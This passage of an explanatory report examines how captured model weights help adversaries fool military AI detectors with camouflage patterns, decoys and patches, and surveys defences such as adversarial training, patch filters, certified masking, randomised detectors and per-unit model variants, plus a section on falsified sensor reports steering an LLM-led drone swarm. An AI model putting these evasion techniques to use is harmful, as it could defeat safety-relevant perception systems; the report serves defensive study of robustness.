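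Knowing the weights made the attack much more effective in the digital tests. Without an attack, average precision for the hidden drone was at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.08 or less when the adversary had the weights, and to between 0.33 and 0.64 when the adversary had to use surrogate models of other designs. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

A sensor used in the field would have to detect drones much further away than 7 metres. If the drone carried the extra transmitter, both signals would weaken together with distance, so range might matter less than it does for a painted pattern, though the study did not test this. The method would also be pointless for drones like the ones that flew towards Zaporizhzhia without sending radio signals, because they have no signal to hide.

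### Decoys

Zhang and colleagues left decoys to future work, so their scepticism applies only to attacks that hide objects from detection. In their scenario, an adversary could use decoys to flood an AI system with false detections and keep the staff who check them busy, at least until the staff start to ignore the system.

Raising an alert with a decoy is easier than hiding a vehicle, because the decoy has to fool the detector only occasionally, whereas the vehicle has to fool it in nearly every frame. Under the assumptions behind the 3.3-second figure, a decoy detected in only 1 percent of frames would raise an alert every 3.3 seconds on average. The builder can also make a decoy's main features large enough to see from a distance. To draw a strike drone, however, the decoy would have to keep the tracker locked on for the whole approach, and often convince a pilot too.

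No study here tested a military decoy, but *FlyTrap* did compare its optimised umbrella patterns with plain photographs of the tracked person in digital tests. When person and place were familiar, the photographs scored 36 percent and the best optimised patterns 54 percent, again averaged over several definitions of success. When both were new, the scores were 13 and 34 percent. The photographs therefore worked some of the time without any knowledge of the model, and optimisation added about 20 percentage points.

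An inflatable tank may fool a detector because it resembles the tanks in the training pictures. A captured copy of the model would then be most useful for testing the dummy before deployment, for instance to find out whether the model detects it from above or whether the dummy needs a longer barrel. The weights would matter more for designing a cheap object that looks like a tank only to the model, such as a painted sheet. But an operator watching the video would probably reject the sheet as a target, so it would work best against a drone that attacks without human approval.

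Both armies in Ukraine use dummies, but that alone does not show that anyone has tuned one to fool a particular AI model. Dummies were common long before drones carried detectors, and an army that wanted to fool human pilots would build similar ones.

### Nets, smoke and ordinary camouflage

According to Zhang and colleagues, ordinary ways of hiding are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than adversarial examples. They support this with tests on sound and radar, but give no figures for nets, smoke or dummies.

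In the sound test, a model identified speakers from recordings. Adversarial noise reduced its accuracy to 70 percent, even though the adversary knew the model completely and could insert the noise digitally. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 percent and slowing the recordings down reduced it to 32 percent, and neither of these simpler methods required the weights.

In the radar test, researchers simulated a metal reflector one foot wide on each vehicle. The detector's score fell from 57 to 32 out of 100, again without any use of the weights. After the researchers retrained the detector on images that included the reflectors, the score returned to 56. Simple methods can therefore stop working too. A reflector also shows up as a bright spot, which may attract attention.

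None of the camouflage studies compares the cost of an optimised pattern with that of a net, so this comparison is based on how each works. A thick net hides a tank from people and from every camera-based detector, whatever its weights. It still works after the enemy updates the model, and designing it doesn't require a captured drone. It may not work perfectly, since Ukraine already tests its models on tanks under nets. Smoke can block the view completely, but only briefly, and some kinds let through the heat that thermal cameras record.

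A printed pattern is cheap to copy, but designing one takes specialists and preferably a current copy of the model. The pattern does nothing against an artillery observer with binoculars, and may do little against a different manufacturer's drone. Its main advantage is that it can stay on a vehicle that is driving or firing, when smoke would drift off and a heavy net would get in the way.

An army could also print an optimised pattern on nets and uniforms that it was going to buy anyway. The extra cost might then be small, and the useful comparison would be with ordinary camouflage in the same colours. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage* made this kind of comparison, and people in random patterns scored 59 to 70, while people in optimised patterns of the same colours scored 26 to 29. If even a quarter of that gain survived outdoors, the pattern might be worth adding to normal camouflage,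 though it would not be a good reason to stop using nets.

### What operational testing is missing

*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from DARPA, the US military's research agency, acknowledges that researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratory conditions. It introduces SABER, a programme to test attacks on AI systems in the settings where forces would use them. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's presentation to potential contractors, says the Department of Defense had no test ground where a team could combine physical, electronic and digital attacks, no adequate tools or tested procedures for such a team, and no guidelines for certifying one.

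The camouflage studies measure how attacks affect a detector's score, whereas SABER is meant to measure how they affect the mission. A drone could complete its mission even if its detector missed the target in half of all frames, or it could fail because of one error at the wrong moment. In SABER's first exercise, a team of attackers tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, the team tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions.

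SABER's main measure also takes account of time and cost:

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C).

An attack's score is 1 / (aP + bT + cC), where P is the share of the system's performance that remains under attack, T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack on a common scale, and a, b and c are weights that add up to 1. Suppose each weight is one third and the scale runs from 0 to 1. An attack that halves a vehicle's speed but takes the maximum time and money scores 1.2. One that leaves 70 percent of the speed but takes a fifth of the maximum time and money scores 2.7. On this measure, a mediocre trick that soldiers can set up in an afternoon may beat an excellent pattern that takes months. The research on camouflage lacks this comparison.

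The programme could also measure how much a captured copy helps an attacker. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the experiments will give attackers different levels of access, including white-box and black-box. If the same team attacked the same drone with and without the weights, the difference in mission failures would be a much better estimate of that help than any digital score. The attackers also have to deal with several sensors at once, and the assessment includes a human supervisor's decisions.

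No results appear to be public yet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. AFCEA, a military communications association, describes a schedule of four months of planning followed by nine months of exercises with ground vehicles. If that schedule began around when the contracts were announced, the ground exercises would end in the first half of 2027 and the drone exercises about nine months later. The results may stay secret even then, because DARPA classifies the programme as Secret and must approve any publication.

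There is equally little public evidence from combat. In March 2025, Bastian wrote that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. The war in Ukraine has changed a great deal in the 21 months since, but the published accounts of the Russian modules that Ukraine recovered in 2026 contain no case in which a captured model helped to fool other units in combat. An army that had managed this would probably keep it secret, though.

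## What still protects a unit when the adversary knows its weights?

By Kerckhoffs's principle, a force should want a model that still gives right answers when the enemy knows it completely. Many published defences look good when tested against patterns designed for an undefended model. That test means little after a capture, because the adversary can design patterns against the defended model, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

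### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to the training set, each with its correct label. The developer's software first changes a picture in the direction that most increases the loss, as an adversary would, and then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the changed picture right. As a formula, the developer looks for weights that

minimise the average over pictures of [ the largest L(f(x + d), y) for any d of size at most e ].

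The toy detector A missed a truck when the adversary moved all four of its measurements by 0.15. Training on the altered truck might raise A's offset from −0.32 to −0.20. The altered truck would then score 0.02, and A would report it. But a warm rock that used to score −0.05 would now score 0.07, and A would report that too. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold involves the same trade-off. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that patches succeeded against a small detector, YOLO11s, 67 percent of the time at a confidence threshold of 0.1 and 84 percent at 0.7.

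Real training adjusts every weight and can find better compromises, but the loss of accuracy varies a lot. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that the earlier adversarial training schemes it reviews all lowered accuracy. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites one defence that lowered a detector's score on ordinary pictures by 36 percent. In newer experiments the loss is often only a few points. The finished model runs as fast as before, which makes the method attractive for a cheap drone.

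The protection mostly covers the kind of change used in training. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a person detector that other researchers had trained against faint changes of up to about 3 percent of the brightness scale per pixel. The attackers in these tests knew the model and the defence. Scores are average precision from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the scores with an added filter, described below.

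| Attack | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96 |
| Faint changes to the whole picture | 93–94 | 93–95 |
| Patch held in front of the body | 55 | 88 |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 10 | 62 |
| Pattern over all clothing | 29 | 70 |
| Pattern in camouflage colours over all clothing | 40 | 55 |

Training on faint changes therefore did little against bold patterns, which are the ones an army can paint.

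A developer can train on bold patches instead, but the adversary can then design new ones. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) spent several rounds designing patches against the current version of a YOLOv10 detector and then training the detector on them. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 0.59 to 0.58. Later detectors resisted patches better on average, but new patches still worked on them. In the simplest version, with one patch per round, optimised patches lowered average precision by 0.10 more than plain grey squares did. Detectors trained only on the newest patches became weaker against older ones, so a developer has to keep all the patches for training.

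Designing one patch took about 3.5 hours on a desktop computer with a good graphics card. An adversary who captured a hardened unit could therefore design a new patch the same day, though printing it and testing it outdoors would take longer.

Forces may also lack the pictures that such training needs. Wang and colleagues worked with fewer than 1,000 images from an overhead traffic camera. They blacked out the background in training pictures and put randomly coloured patches, rather than computed attacks, on the cars, so that the detector learned to rely on the rest of the car. The detector's confidence in ordinary cars stayed above 0.90, and its confidence in attacked cars was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. Tests with printed patches also showed a gain. However, the adversary could use only one patch on the roof, and a rise in average confidence doesn't show how many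 more cars the detector would find.

### Finding the pattern and removing it

Patch detection puts a filter in front of the model. It searches each picture for areas that look like an attack and blurs them or paints them over.

The filter in the table looks for unusually strong contrast at several levels of detail. An attacker who knew its threshold could evade it by keeping the pattern's brightness within a narrow range. This cut an ordinary detector's score to 59, but the adversarially trained detector still scored 93 because it resists weak patterns. The attacker therefore has to choose between a strong pattern that the filter catches and a weak one that the detector can withstand. This is the best result here against attackers who know the whole defence, but camouflage colours still cut the score to 55, and to 32 on another detector. The method also has to run the detector on four versions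 of every picture.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images. Without a defence, the detectors scored 31 on average. With the best filter, NutNet, they scored 77 against patches designed without considering the filter. Most filters did much worse when attackers took the defences into account. PAD held up relatively well, partly because it relies on a large, complex model that is hard to optimise against, but it takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a drone in flight.

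Patterns that look natural were harder for the filters to find, but they were also weaker. Detectors with no defence scored 71 to 73 against two natural-looking designs, but only 34 to 44 against three more conspicuous ones. An adversary who uses natural-looking patterns to avoid the filters therefore disrupts detection less.

How well a filter works also depends on what it was trained to detect. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, some classifiers recognised patched pictures about 99 percent of the time when the same patch had appeared in training, but a different image model did best on unfamiliar patches. The same study found that camera noise can help the attacker. Patches alone cut one standard classifier's accuracy from 83 to 61 percent, and adding simulated noise lowered it to between 12 and 20 percent. Noise from a cheap camera at dusk may therefore make a drone easier to fool, even though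 poor visibility also hides the patch's detail.

A filter meant to remove adversarial patches can also hide objects the unit needs to detect. In physical tests, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the picture. It could also remove a tank with a suspicious pattern over its whole surface, and someone with a captured unit could test whether it does.

### Defences with a proof

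A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the output. For example, the absolute values of toy detector A's weights add up to 2.0, so changing each measurement by at most 0.15 can lower the score by at most 0.30. A will still report any vehicle whose score starts above 0.30, whatever the adversary knows. The truck's score starts at 0.20, so its guarantee covers only changes below 0.10 to each measurement.

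Deep networks have no such simple sum. One method, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of a picture and combines the answers. Wang and colleagues call it impractical for detectors because it needs thousands of runs per frame, and its guarantee covers small changes spread over the picture rather than patches.

Defences against patches usually black out one part of the picture at a time. If the patch is small enough, at least one mask covers it completely, and the model gets a picture without the attack. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains that the guarantee this provides covers every possible patch within the stated limits, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Some methods guarantee only a warning, not a right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of guarantee to pictures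 that earlier methods could not cover, such as those the model already gets wrong without an attack.

Certified defences have severe limits for military use. Zheng and colleagues note that ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, must be given the number and size of the patches in advance, and that the computation it needs grows exponentially with their number. Against a single patch, it raised one detector's score from 32 to 69. The best filters reached 87 but offer no guarantee. A bigger problem is camouflage over the whole vehicle, because any mask large enough to cover the pattern also covers the vehicle. *CertMask* (2025) lists video and patches of unknown size as future work.

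### Secret steps inside the unit

Some defences change the image in a secret way before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tried shuffling the pixels of small test images. The shuffling made attacks much less effective, no matter how much the adversary knew about the model, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 20 percent.

This works only while the adversary doesn't know the shuffle. A unit has to apply it to every frame, so a captured unit contains it. Suppose a drone swaps the edge and heat readings before passing them to a matching version of detector A. Someone who has the software can undo the swap and find the same best change to the truck as before.

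A step that blocks the gradient calculation is not much better. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested a filter based on image compression, which has no useful gradient. They attacked it by calculating as if the filter left the picture unchanged. Against the patch held in front of the body, the adversarially trained detector scored 53 with the filter and 55 without it.

Random layers use numbers that the unit draws after the capture, so the adversary can't know them. But the adversary knows how they can affect the model, and can search for a pattern that works on average across them, just as it does for weather and camera angles. If a drone chose at random between toy detectors A and B in each frame, the change that fools both would work whichever one the drone picked.

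Randomness helps more when the possible models disagree strongly. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cars that generates ten different detectors from random noise for each frame. Each detector works on pixels shuffled in its own way. In one test, the detectors missed, mislabelled or badly misplaced a patched stop sign in 20 percent of frames, compared with 73 percent for the undefended detector. Without the shuffling, random weights reduced the figure only to 61 percent. Fresh randomness keeps some of its value after the enemy captures a unit, unlike a fixed secret, but it requires running many models.

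### What a small computer can run

Wu and colleagues also measured how long each defence takes. An undefended detector takes 1 unit of time per picture and has an average precision of 0.562 on ordinary pictures.

| Defence | Time per picture | Score on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 0.539 |
| Smoothing areas of strong contrast | 1.1 | 0.472 |
| Finding and filling in patches (SAC) | 5.6 | 0.558 |
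| Image compression | 6.7 | 0.537 |
| Ten random detectors | 13.1 | 0.541 |
| Certified masking (ObjectSeeker) | 96.6 | 0.557 |

On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer for robots, the plain detector processed 67 frames a second and the ten random detectors processed 5.4. Certified masking would process less than one frame a second, a figure calculated by division. At that rate, a drone flying at 30 metres a second would travel more than 40 metres between frames.

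A tracker can reduce this extra computing time by running the defence only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. Patches often start to work only at close range, so a car's detector may follow a stop sign for a while and then suddenly lose it. In a second version of *AdROD*, a simple tracker predicts where each object should be and switches on the random detectors if an object vanishes abruptly for more than three frames. The tracker adds about 3 percent to the normal running time. With the defence switched on, the system still processed about 14 frames a second. In an outdoor test, the attack succeeded in 5.8 percent of frames.

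This could suit a strike drone, which may detect a vehicle from too far away to resolve a painted pattern. The tracker would then have a record of the vehicle's position if the pattern later hid it from the detector. The rule would not help with a vehicle that the detector had never found, and an adversary who knew the rule could try to design camouflage that works from the first frame. Smoke would also make objects vanish abruptly, so it could force the drone into its slower mode.

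### Looking at several scales

After the Jeep trial, in which patches stopped working above about 100 feet, Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommended enlarging and shrinking each picture and running a separate model for each scale. They consider a patch extremely unlikely to work at every scale, and if the models disagree, the software can flag the picture for a person to check. A version that needs less computing uses one model that recognises targets when they are very small, which forces the adversary to use enormous patterns.

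The RAND study didn't test either idea against an adversary who had planned for it. An adversary who holds all the models can search for a pattern that works at every scale. Camouflage that changes a vehicle's overall colour may survive shrinking better than a detailed patch, as the tests on aerial photographs suggested. Each extra scale requires another detector run, so a cheap board might handle two or three.

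### A second sensor

A printed pattern that fools a camera shouldn't fool a radar, but radar models have their own weaknesses. In RAND's radar simulation, small reflectors on the vehicles cut the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent, and retraining brought it back to 56. Reflectors scattered elsewhere in the scene had no effect. But RAND expected that large enough reflectors could obscure a scene completely, and retraining can't recover a vehicle that the radar no longer shows.

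Combining sensors is also difficult, even when nobody is attacking the system. In March 2018 a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to RAND's summary of the official investigation, two of the three sensors failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds the system changed its label for her at least six times, discarding the record of her movement each time. When it labelled her "other", it treated her as stationary. This left it with too little data on her movement to predict in time that it needed to brake.

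Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and the investigators reported that the change would have prevented the collision. The RAND researchers conclude that software should first determine whether new detections belong to an object it is already tracking, and label the object afterwards. The same fix would help against an adversary. Without it, a pattern that made a tank's label switch back and forth between "truck" and "tractor" could erase the drone's record of the tank.

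The rule for combining sensors also determines which attacks are easy. Suppose a pattern hides a tank from the camera's model in 80 percent of frames and a reflector hides it from the radar's model in 50 percent, independently. If the drone reports a tank when either sensor finds one, it misses the tank in 40 percent of frames, compared with 90 percent if both sensors must agree. The first rule makes hiding harder but decoys easier, because a decoy has to fool only one sensor.

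A drone that combines its sensors on board carries this rule in its software, so an adversary who captures the drone gets the rule along with the weights. The adversary can then learn which sensor to attack and for how many frames. If the rule runs at a command post instead, capturing the drone doesn't expose it, but the drone can use the rule only while it has a link. A second sensor would also add noticeably to the price and weight of a $448 drone. Tracking is the easiest of these checks to put on a drone because it needs only a little software.

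A person can look for things that no model was trained to notice, such as a tank made of painted canvas. But in RAND's scenario, people have time for only a small share of the pictures, so they review what the software has flagged. This catches decoys but not hidden vehicles, which the software never flags. If a drone loses its link, no one can review what it flags.

### Layered checks in a drone swarm

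*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) simulates three drones that collect data from 20 ground sensors. A language model reads a report on each sensor's waiting data, battery and signal, and decides which sensors the drones should visit. The adversary falsifies the reports without tampering with the model.

The researchers built five layers of defence:

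1. The first checks that a report has a valid signature and physically possible values.
2. The second compares the reported signal and battery with its own calculations from the drones' routes and past visits.
3. The third checks whether the amount of waiting data could have changed as reported.
4. The fourth corrects schedules that neglect a sensor for too long.
5. The fifth keeps a log and hands control to a simple scheduler, without a language model, if the other layers keep raising objections.

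In the most relevant test, the adversary had taken over the perception unit that writes the reports and could therefore sign false ones. The test measures data loss relative to an undefended swarm that nobody attacks.

| Active layers | Share of steps in which the drones followed the adversary's exact plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 3.16 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.2% | 5.51 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 0.2% | 2.24 |
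| All five | 0.2% | 2.24 |

The first layer made no difference because the signatures were genuine. The second stopped the adversary from steering the swarm but made the mission go worse. Whenever it rejected a report, the software reused the last one it had accepted, so the language model kept planning with old information. The simple scheduler recovered much of the loss by ignoring the live reports, but it was in charge 94 percent of the time, which meant the adversary had effectively switched off the language model.

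Homaei and colleagues also gave an adversary its own copy of the public language model. At each step, the adversary tried eight false reports on the copy and sent the one that looked most damaging. All five layers were active, and to avoid the second, the adversary had to keep its distortions to about 2 percent. The average cost was 1.08, compared with 1.02 for an adversary that used a stand-in for the model, and the difference was not statistically significant. In two of the 30 runs, however, using the copy more than doubled the losses.

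Knowing the weights helped the adversary little here because the checks left so little for it to change. All five layers together took about an eighth of a millisecond per decision, so even a cheap drone could run them. But they work because the software has the sensors' positions and can calculate how strong each signal should be. A drone photographing an unfamiliar field has no comparable formula for whether there should be a tank in it.

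## Does giving units different models protect the rest of the force?

No published defence fully protects a detector whose weights the adversary knows. A force can also accept that the adversary will fool the captured model, and try to limit how many other units the same attack will fool. This requires model variants, which do the same task with different weights or a different structure.

### How much of the force one attack can reach

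Suppose a force splits its units into k equal groups and gives each group its own variant. An adversary captures one unit and designs a pattern that fools the captured variant with probability d and any other variant with probability t. On average, the pattern then fools this share of the force:

affected share = d/k + t(1 − 1/k).

The term d/k comes from the group that runs the captured variant, and t(1 − 1/k) comes from all the other groups. The table uses d = 0.9 and two values of t, chosen only for illustration.

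| Number of variants | Affected share if t = 0.5 | Affected share if t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 54% | 18% |
| 100 | 50% | 11% |

Ten variants cut the share of units affected from 90 percent to 54 percent if half of all attacks transfer between variants (t = 0.5), and to 18 percent if a tenth do (t = 0.1). Adding more variants soon stops helping because the share can't fall below t. Three variants with t = 0.1 protect more units than a hundred with t = 0.5, so a force would do better to make a few very different variants than many similar ones.

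The benefit also depends on how many drones go after the same target. Suppose three drones with randomly chosen variants search for one camouflaged tank, and the force has ten variants with t = 0.1. If the drones' errors are independent, the chance that the camouflage pattern fools all three is 0.18³, or about 0.6 percent. With a shared model it could be close to 90 percent, since a pattern that fools one drone will probably fool the others. Variety helps less against a decoy, which only has to attract one of the three drones. Its chance of success falls from around 90 percent to about 45 percent (1 − 0.82³).

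Some theory supports the idea that dissimilar models share fewer weaknesses. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies sets of models that do a task about equally well in different ways. It proves that, for simple linear models, how well an attack on one model transfers to another depends directly on how similar the two are. In its experiments, as attacks on the best model grew stronger, the most resistant alternative in the set resembled that model less.

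### Ways to make variants

The simplest way to give units different models is to train the same network again from a new random starting point. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (2021) considers a company that sells a model to many customers, one of whom is hostile. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained ten networks on small photographs and ten on traffic signs. Depending on the attack, between 5.4 and 27 percent of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled another. Each network took about an hour to train on a data-centre GPU.

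*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure for a system in daily use. Gmail uses a network called Magika to identify file types and send each attachment to the right malware scanner. Google had published the weights that Gmail used, which had much the same effect as a capture. With the exact weights, the researchers could make Magika misidentify about 90 percent of files by changing a few bytes. When they designed the changes on a network trained from a different random start, changing ten bytes fooled Magika 35 percent of the time.

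A developer can also train each variant on different pictures, which is why detectors A and B disagreed about dust in the toy example. But labelled combat footage is expensive, and splitting it ten ways would leave each variant with less to learn from. Using different pictures may also add little protection. In RAND's experiment, an adversary whose model had the right structure did only five points worse with its own pictures than with the target's training data.

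Changing the network's structure seems to help more. When Nasr and colleagues varied the number of layers and their size, attacks transferred less often than between networks of the same design. Giving the models slightly different parts of each file had a similar benefit. Cheap drone computers limit the choice of structures, though, because every variant has to run fast enough on the same chip.

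Altering a finished model is much faster than retraining it. The best method from Zhang, Xu and colleagues gives each copy a small component that misdirects an attacker's search, so that searches on two copies find different attacks. Only 0.5 to 9.2 percent of attacks transferred from one copy to another, and each copy needed 2 kilobytes of extra data. With a less effective component, up to 47.7 percent transferred. However, the researchers assumed that secure hardware would hide each copy's parameters. An adversary who had extracted all the parameters could probably remove the component and attack the underlying network, which is the same in every copy.

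Developers can instead train several models together and penalise them for sharing weaknesses. *Learning from Peers* (2025) summarises several such methods. One, called TRS, pushes the models' gradients towards being perpendicular, and another, DVERGE, isolates the fragile features that each model relies on. As *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) explains, the designers of both wanted a group of models that would resist attacks together. A drone with only one member of the group would have no others to outvote its mistakes, but it would still benefit from the low transfer between members. (Neo, a system for replacing leaked models, has the different aim of making each new version resist attacks built on the old ones.)

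Joint training takes a lot of computation because the software has to compare every pair of models. Ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite one project that jointly trained two models and another that trained six. Six might be enough, since by the formula above they would cut the affected share to 23 percent when t = 0.1.

Another option is to give each unit a secret key. Google now uses a key to scramble the bytes of each file with one round of a standard cipher, then passes them to a version of Magika trained on scrambled files. Even an adversary who trained 512 networks with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. Google can keep its key on a server, but a drone would have to carry one. If every drone had a different key, a capture would reveal only that drone's key, but each key needs a separately trained model.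 Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether scrambling would work for harder tasks with subtler patterns, and recognising a tank in a bush is probably one of them.

### VeilNN

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who warned about identical models in phone apps, propose a system called VeilNN that gives each phone its own altered copy. It starts from one trained network, which the developer keeps, and changes it in three ways:

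1. It adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel out. In toy detector A, this would be like adding 0.3 times the heat reading in one place and subtracting it in another.
2. It makes small random changes to the weights. These also stop the added neurons from cancelling exactly, so an adversary can't easily find and delete them.
3. It rearranges the layers by inserting new ones that have no net effect, splitting one layer into two that work side by side, or merging two into one.

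Only the random changes to the weights can stop an attack from transferring, because the other alterations don't change any outputs. Those alterations are meant to make the original network harder to recover.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues support the method with a formula. In it, an attack's success rate on a second copy is at most a constant times the cosine of the angle between the directions in which the two copies are most vulnerable. This cosine is much like the similarity measure that Hong and colleagues used. But the derivation also assumes that the random changes are small. VeilNN splits each layer's effect into components and changes the strength of each one. If no strength changes by more than 10 percent, the cosine can't fall below 0.98. The formula therefore doesn't explain the much larger drop in the experiments, and the case for VeilNN depends on the experimental results.

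The researchers tested image classifiers of several designs, from a simple network to a vision transformer, on handwritten digits and photographs. They designed attacks on one altered copy, tried them on the others and counted any wrong answer as a success. At one setting, 45.51 percent of attacks succeeded on the other copies, compared with 80.03 percent when the adversary held the original network.

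The average defence rate was 49.19 percent across five kinds of attack and a range of moderate settings. The paper defines this rate as 100 percent minus the attack success rate, so just over half of the attacks still worked. The abstract calls the figure an average "defense success", while the conclusion describes it as the amount by which VeilNN reduced the attack success rate. The two descriptions agree only if every attack would have worked without VeilNN. That is plausible for identical copies, but someone who read only the conclusion might think that VeilNN would cut an 80 percent success rate to about 40 percent.

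At the same settings, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 3.29 percent on average. Random changes made directly to the weights, without VeilNN's method, lowered it by up to 22.5 percent.

VeilNN did somewhat better than retraining. As the researchers allowed larger changes to the pictures, the defence rate fell from 56.92 to 35.29 percent for VeilNN and from 44.29 to 29.83 percent for separately retrained networks. Adversarial training scored 0 percent throughout, because if every phone runs the same hardened network, an example that fools one fools all of them. It can still make the first successful attack harder to find.

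The strongest attack in the tests may have been weaker than what a real adversary could use. To simulate an adversary who adapts to VeilNN, the researchers used Ghost, a method that creates many slightly different versions of one captured network and attacks them together. According to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of such methods, Ghost tends to do worse than attacks on several truly different models because its versions are too similar. An adversary with a few captured phones could use those stronger attacks.

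### Protecting the original

Some of the same researchers published a second method, BMO, in *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, October 2026). BMO treats the weights feeding each artificial neuron as an arrow with a length and a direction, and turns the arrow slightly without changing its length. The average defence rate was 68.68 percent, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only about one point. Storing the weights with 16-bit precision, as many small devices do, lowered the defence rate to 59.63 percent.

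These figures look much better than VeilNN's, but part of the difference probably comes from BMO's stricter definition of a successful attack. BMO counted an attack as successful only if it produced the particular wrong label the adversary wanted, while VeilNN counted any error. Attacks that aim for a particular error usually transfer less well between models.

Like VeilNN, BMO is less effective against attacks designed on the original model. With the strongest alterations, it stopped 45.99 percent of those attacks, compared with 89.33 percent of attacks designed on another altered copy. Each copy is the original plus its own random changes, so the original is closer to every copy than the copies are to each other.

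A manufacturer that used either method would therefore have to guard the original as carefully as it would a master key. That should be easier than guarding a shared model, because the original never has to leave the building. But an adversary might be able to approximate the original by averaging the weights of captured copies. If the random changes are independent, averaging n copies shrinks them by a factor of √n, so 25 copies would leave changes about a fifth as large. Zhang, Chen and colleagues recognise that an adversary could compare copies in this way, and VeilNN rearranges the layers partly to make the weights hard to match between copies. BMO keeps the network's structure, so its weights would be easy to match.

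### Models trained after delivery

In Song and colleagues' moving-target method, each car makes its own models after it leaves the factory. The car's computer randomly changes the factory model's weights, then retrains the model on stored pictures until its accuracy stops improving. It repeats this until it has 20 models. Retraining took 11 to 18 passes through the training pictures, compared with 22 to 44 for training from scratch. A Jetson AGX Xavier, the type of robot computer Wu and colleagues used to time their random detectors, needed about 45 minutes to make 20 traffic-sign models. Those were small networks for pictures only 32 pixels across, and a drone's detector would take much longer.

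The adversary in this study has the factory model and its training pictures, but not the new models. Song and colleagues first measured how often an attack on the factory model also fooled one new model of the same design, trained from scratch. The rate was 6.72 percent for handwritten digits, 7.17 percent for traffic signs and 17.3 percent for small photographs.

Voting reduces these rates further. When Song and colleagues tested 20 new models on attacked pictures, all 20 gave the same answer in 49 percent of cases, and that answer was nearly always right. In the rest, their answers differed, which is a sign of an attack. With suitable settings, a majority vote gave the right answer for 98 percent of attacked photographs and traffic signs. If the software referred a case to a person whenever the answers differed too much, the figure for traffic signs came close to 100 percent, but about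 one ordinary sign in 25 caused a false alarm.

Running 20 models on every picture would be slow, so the software can start with three and add more only if they disagree. On average it then used 3.1 to 8.4 models, depending on how much agreement it required, and took about 20 to 50 percent as long as running all 20. A drone that already uses most of its computing power for one detector still couldn't run three.

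Voting also loses some of its value once an adversary captures a car or drone that uses it. The adversary then has 20 models to design a pattern against instead of one, and would try that pattern on other units whose models come from the same factory model. Song and colleagues did not test this attack.

### Why the transfer rates are so far apart

| How the developer makes variants | What the adversary holds | Change to the input | Attacks that transfer |
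|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training (Song and colleagues) | Factory model | As small as possible | 7–17% |
| Separate training (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) | One variant | As small as possible | 5–27% |
| Separate training (Nasr and colleagues) | One variant | 10 bytes | 35% |
| Separate training (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | One variant | Set by a limit, which the tests raised in steps | 56–70% |
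| VeilNN | One variant | Set by a limit | 46% |
| VeilNN | Original | Set by a limit | 80% |

In a single study, Zhang, Chen and colleagues retrained networks separately and attacked them in the same way as VeilNN's copies. A larger share of the attacks transferred with retraining than with VeilNN. The method for making variants therefore can't be the main reason retraining looks far better than VeilNN at the extremes of this table.

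The size of the change probably explains most of the difference. Song and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would fool the factory model, so their adversarial examples barely crossed the line between a right and a wrong answer. Likewise, the smallest change that fools toy detector A fails against B, while a larger one fools both. Song and colleagues also found that their attacks transferred more often when they allowed more distortion. VeilNN's attackers could make changes up to a fixed limit, even if a smaller change would have been enough.

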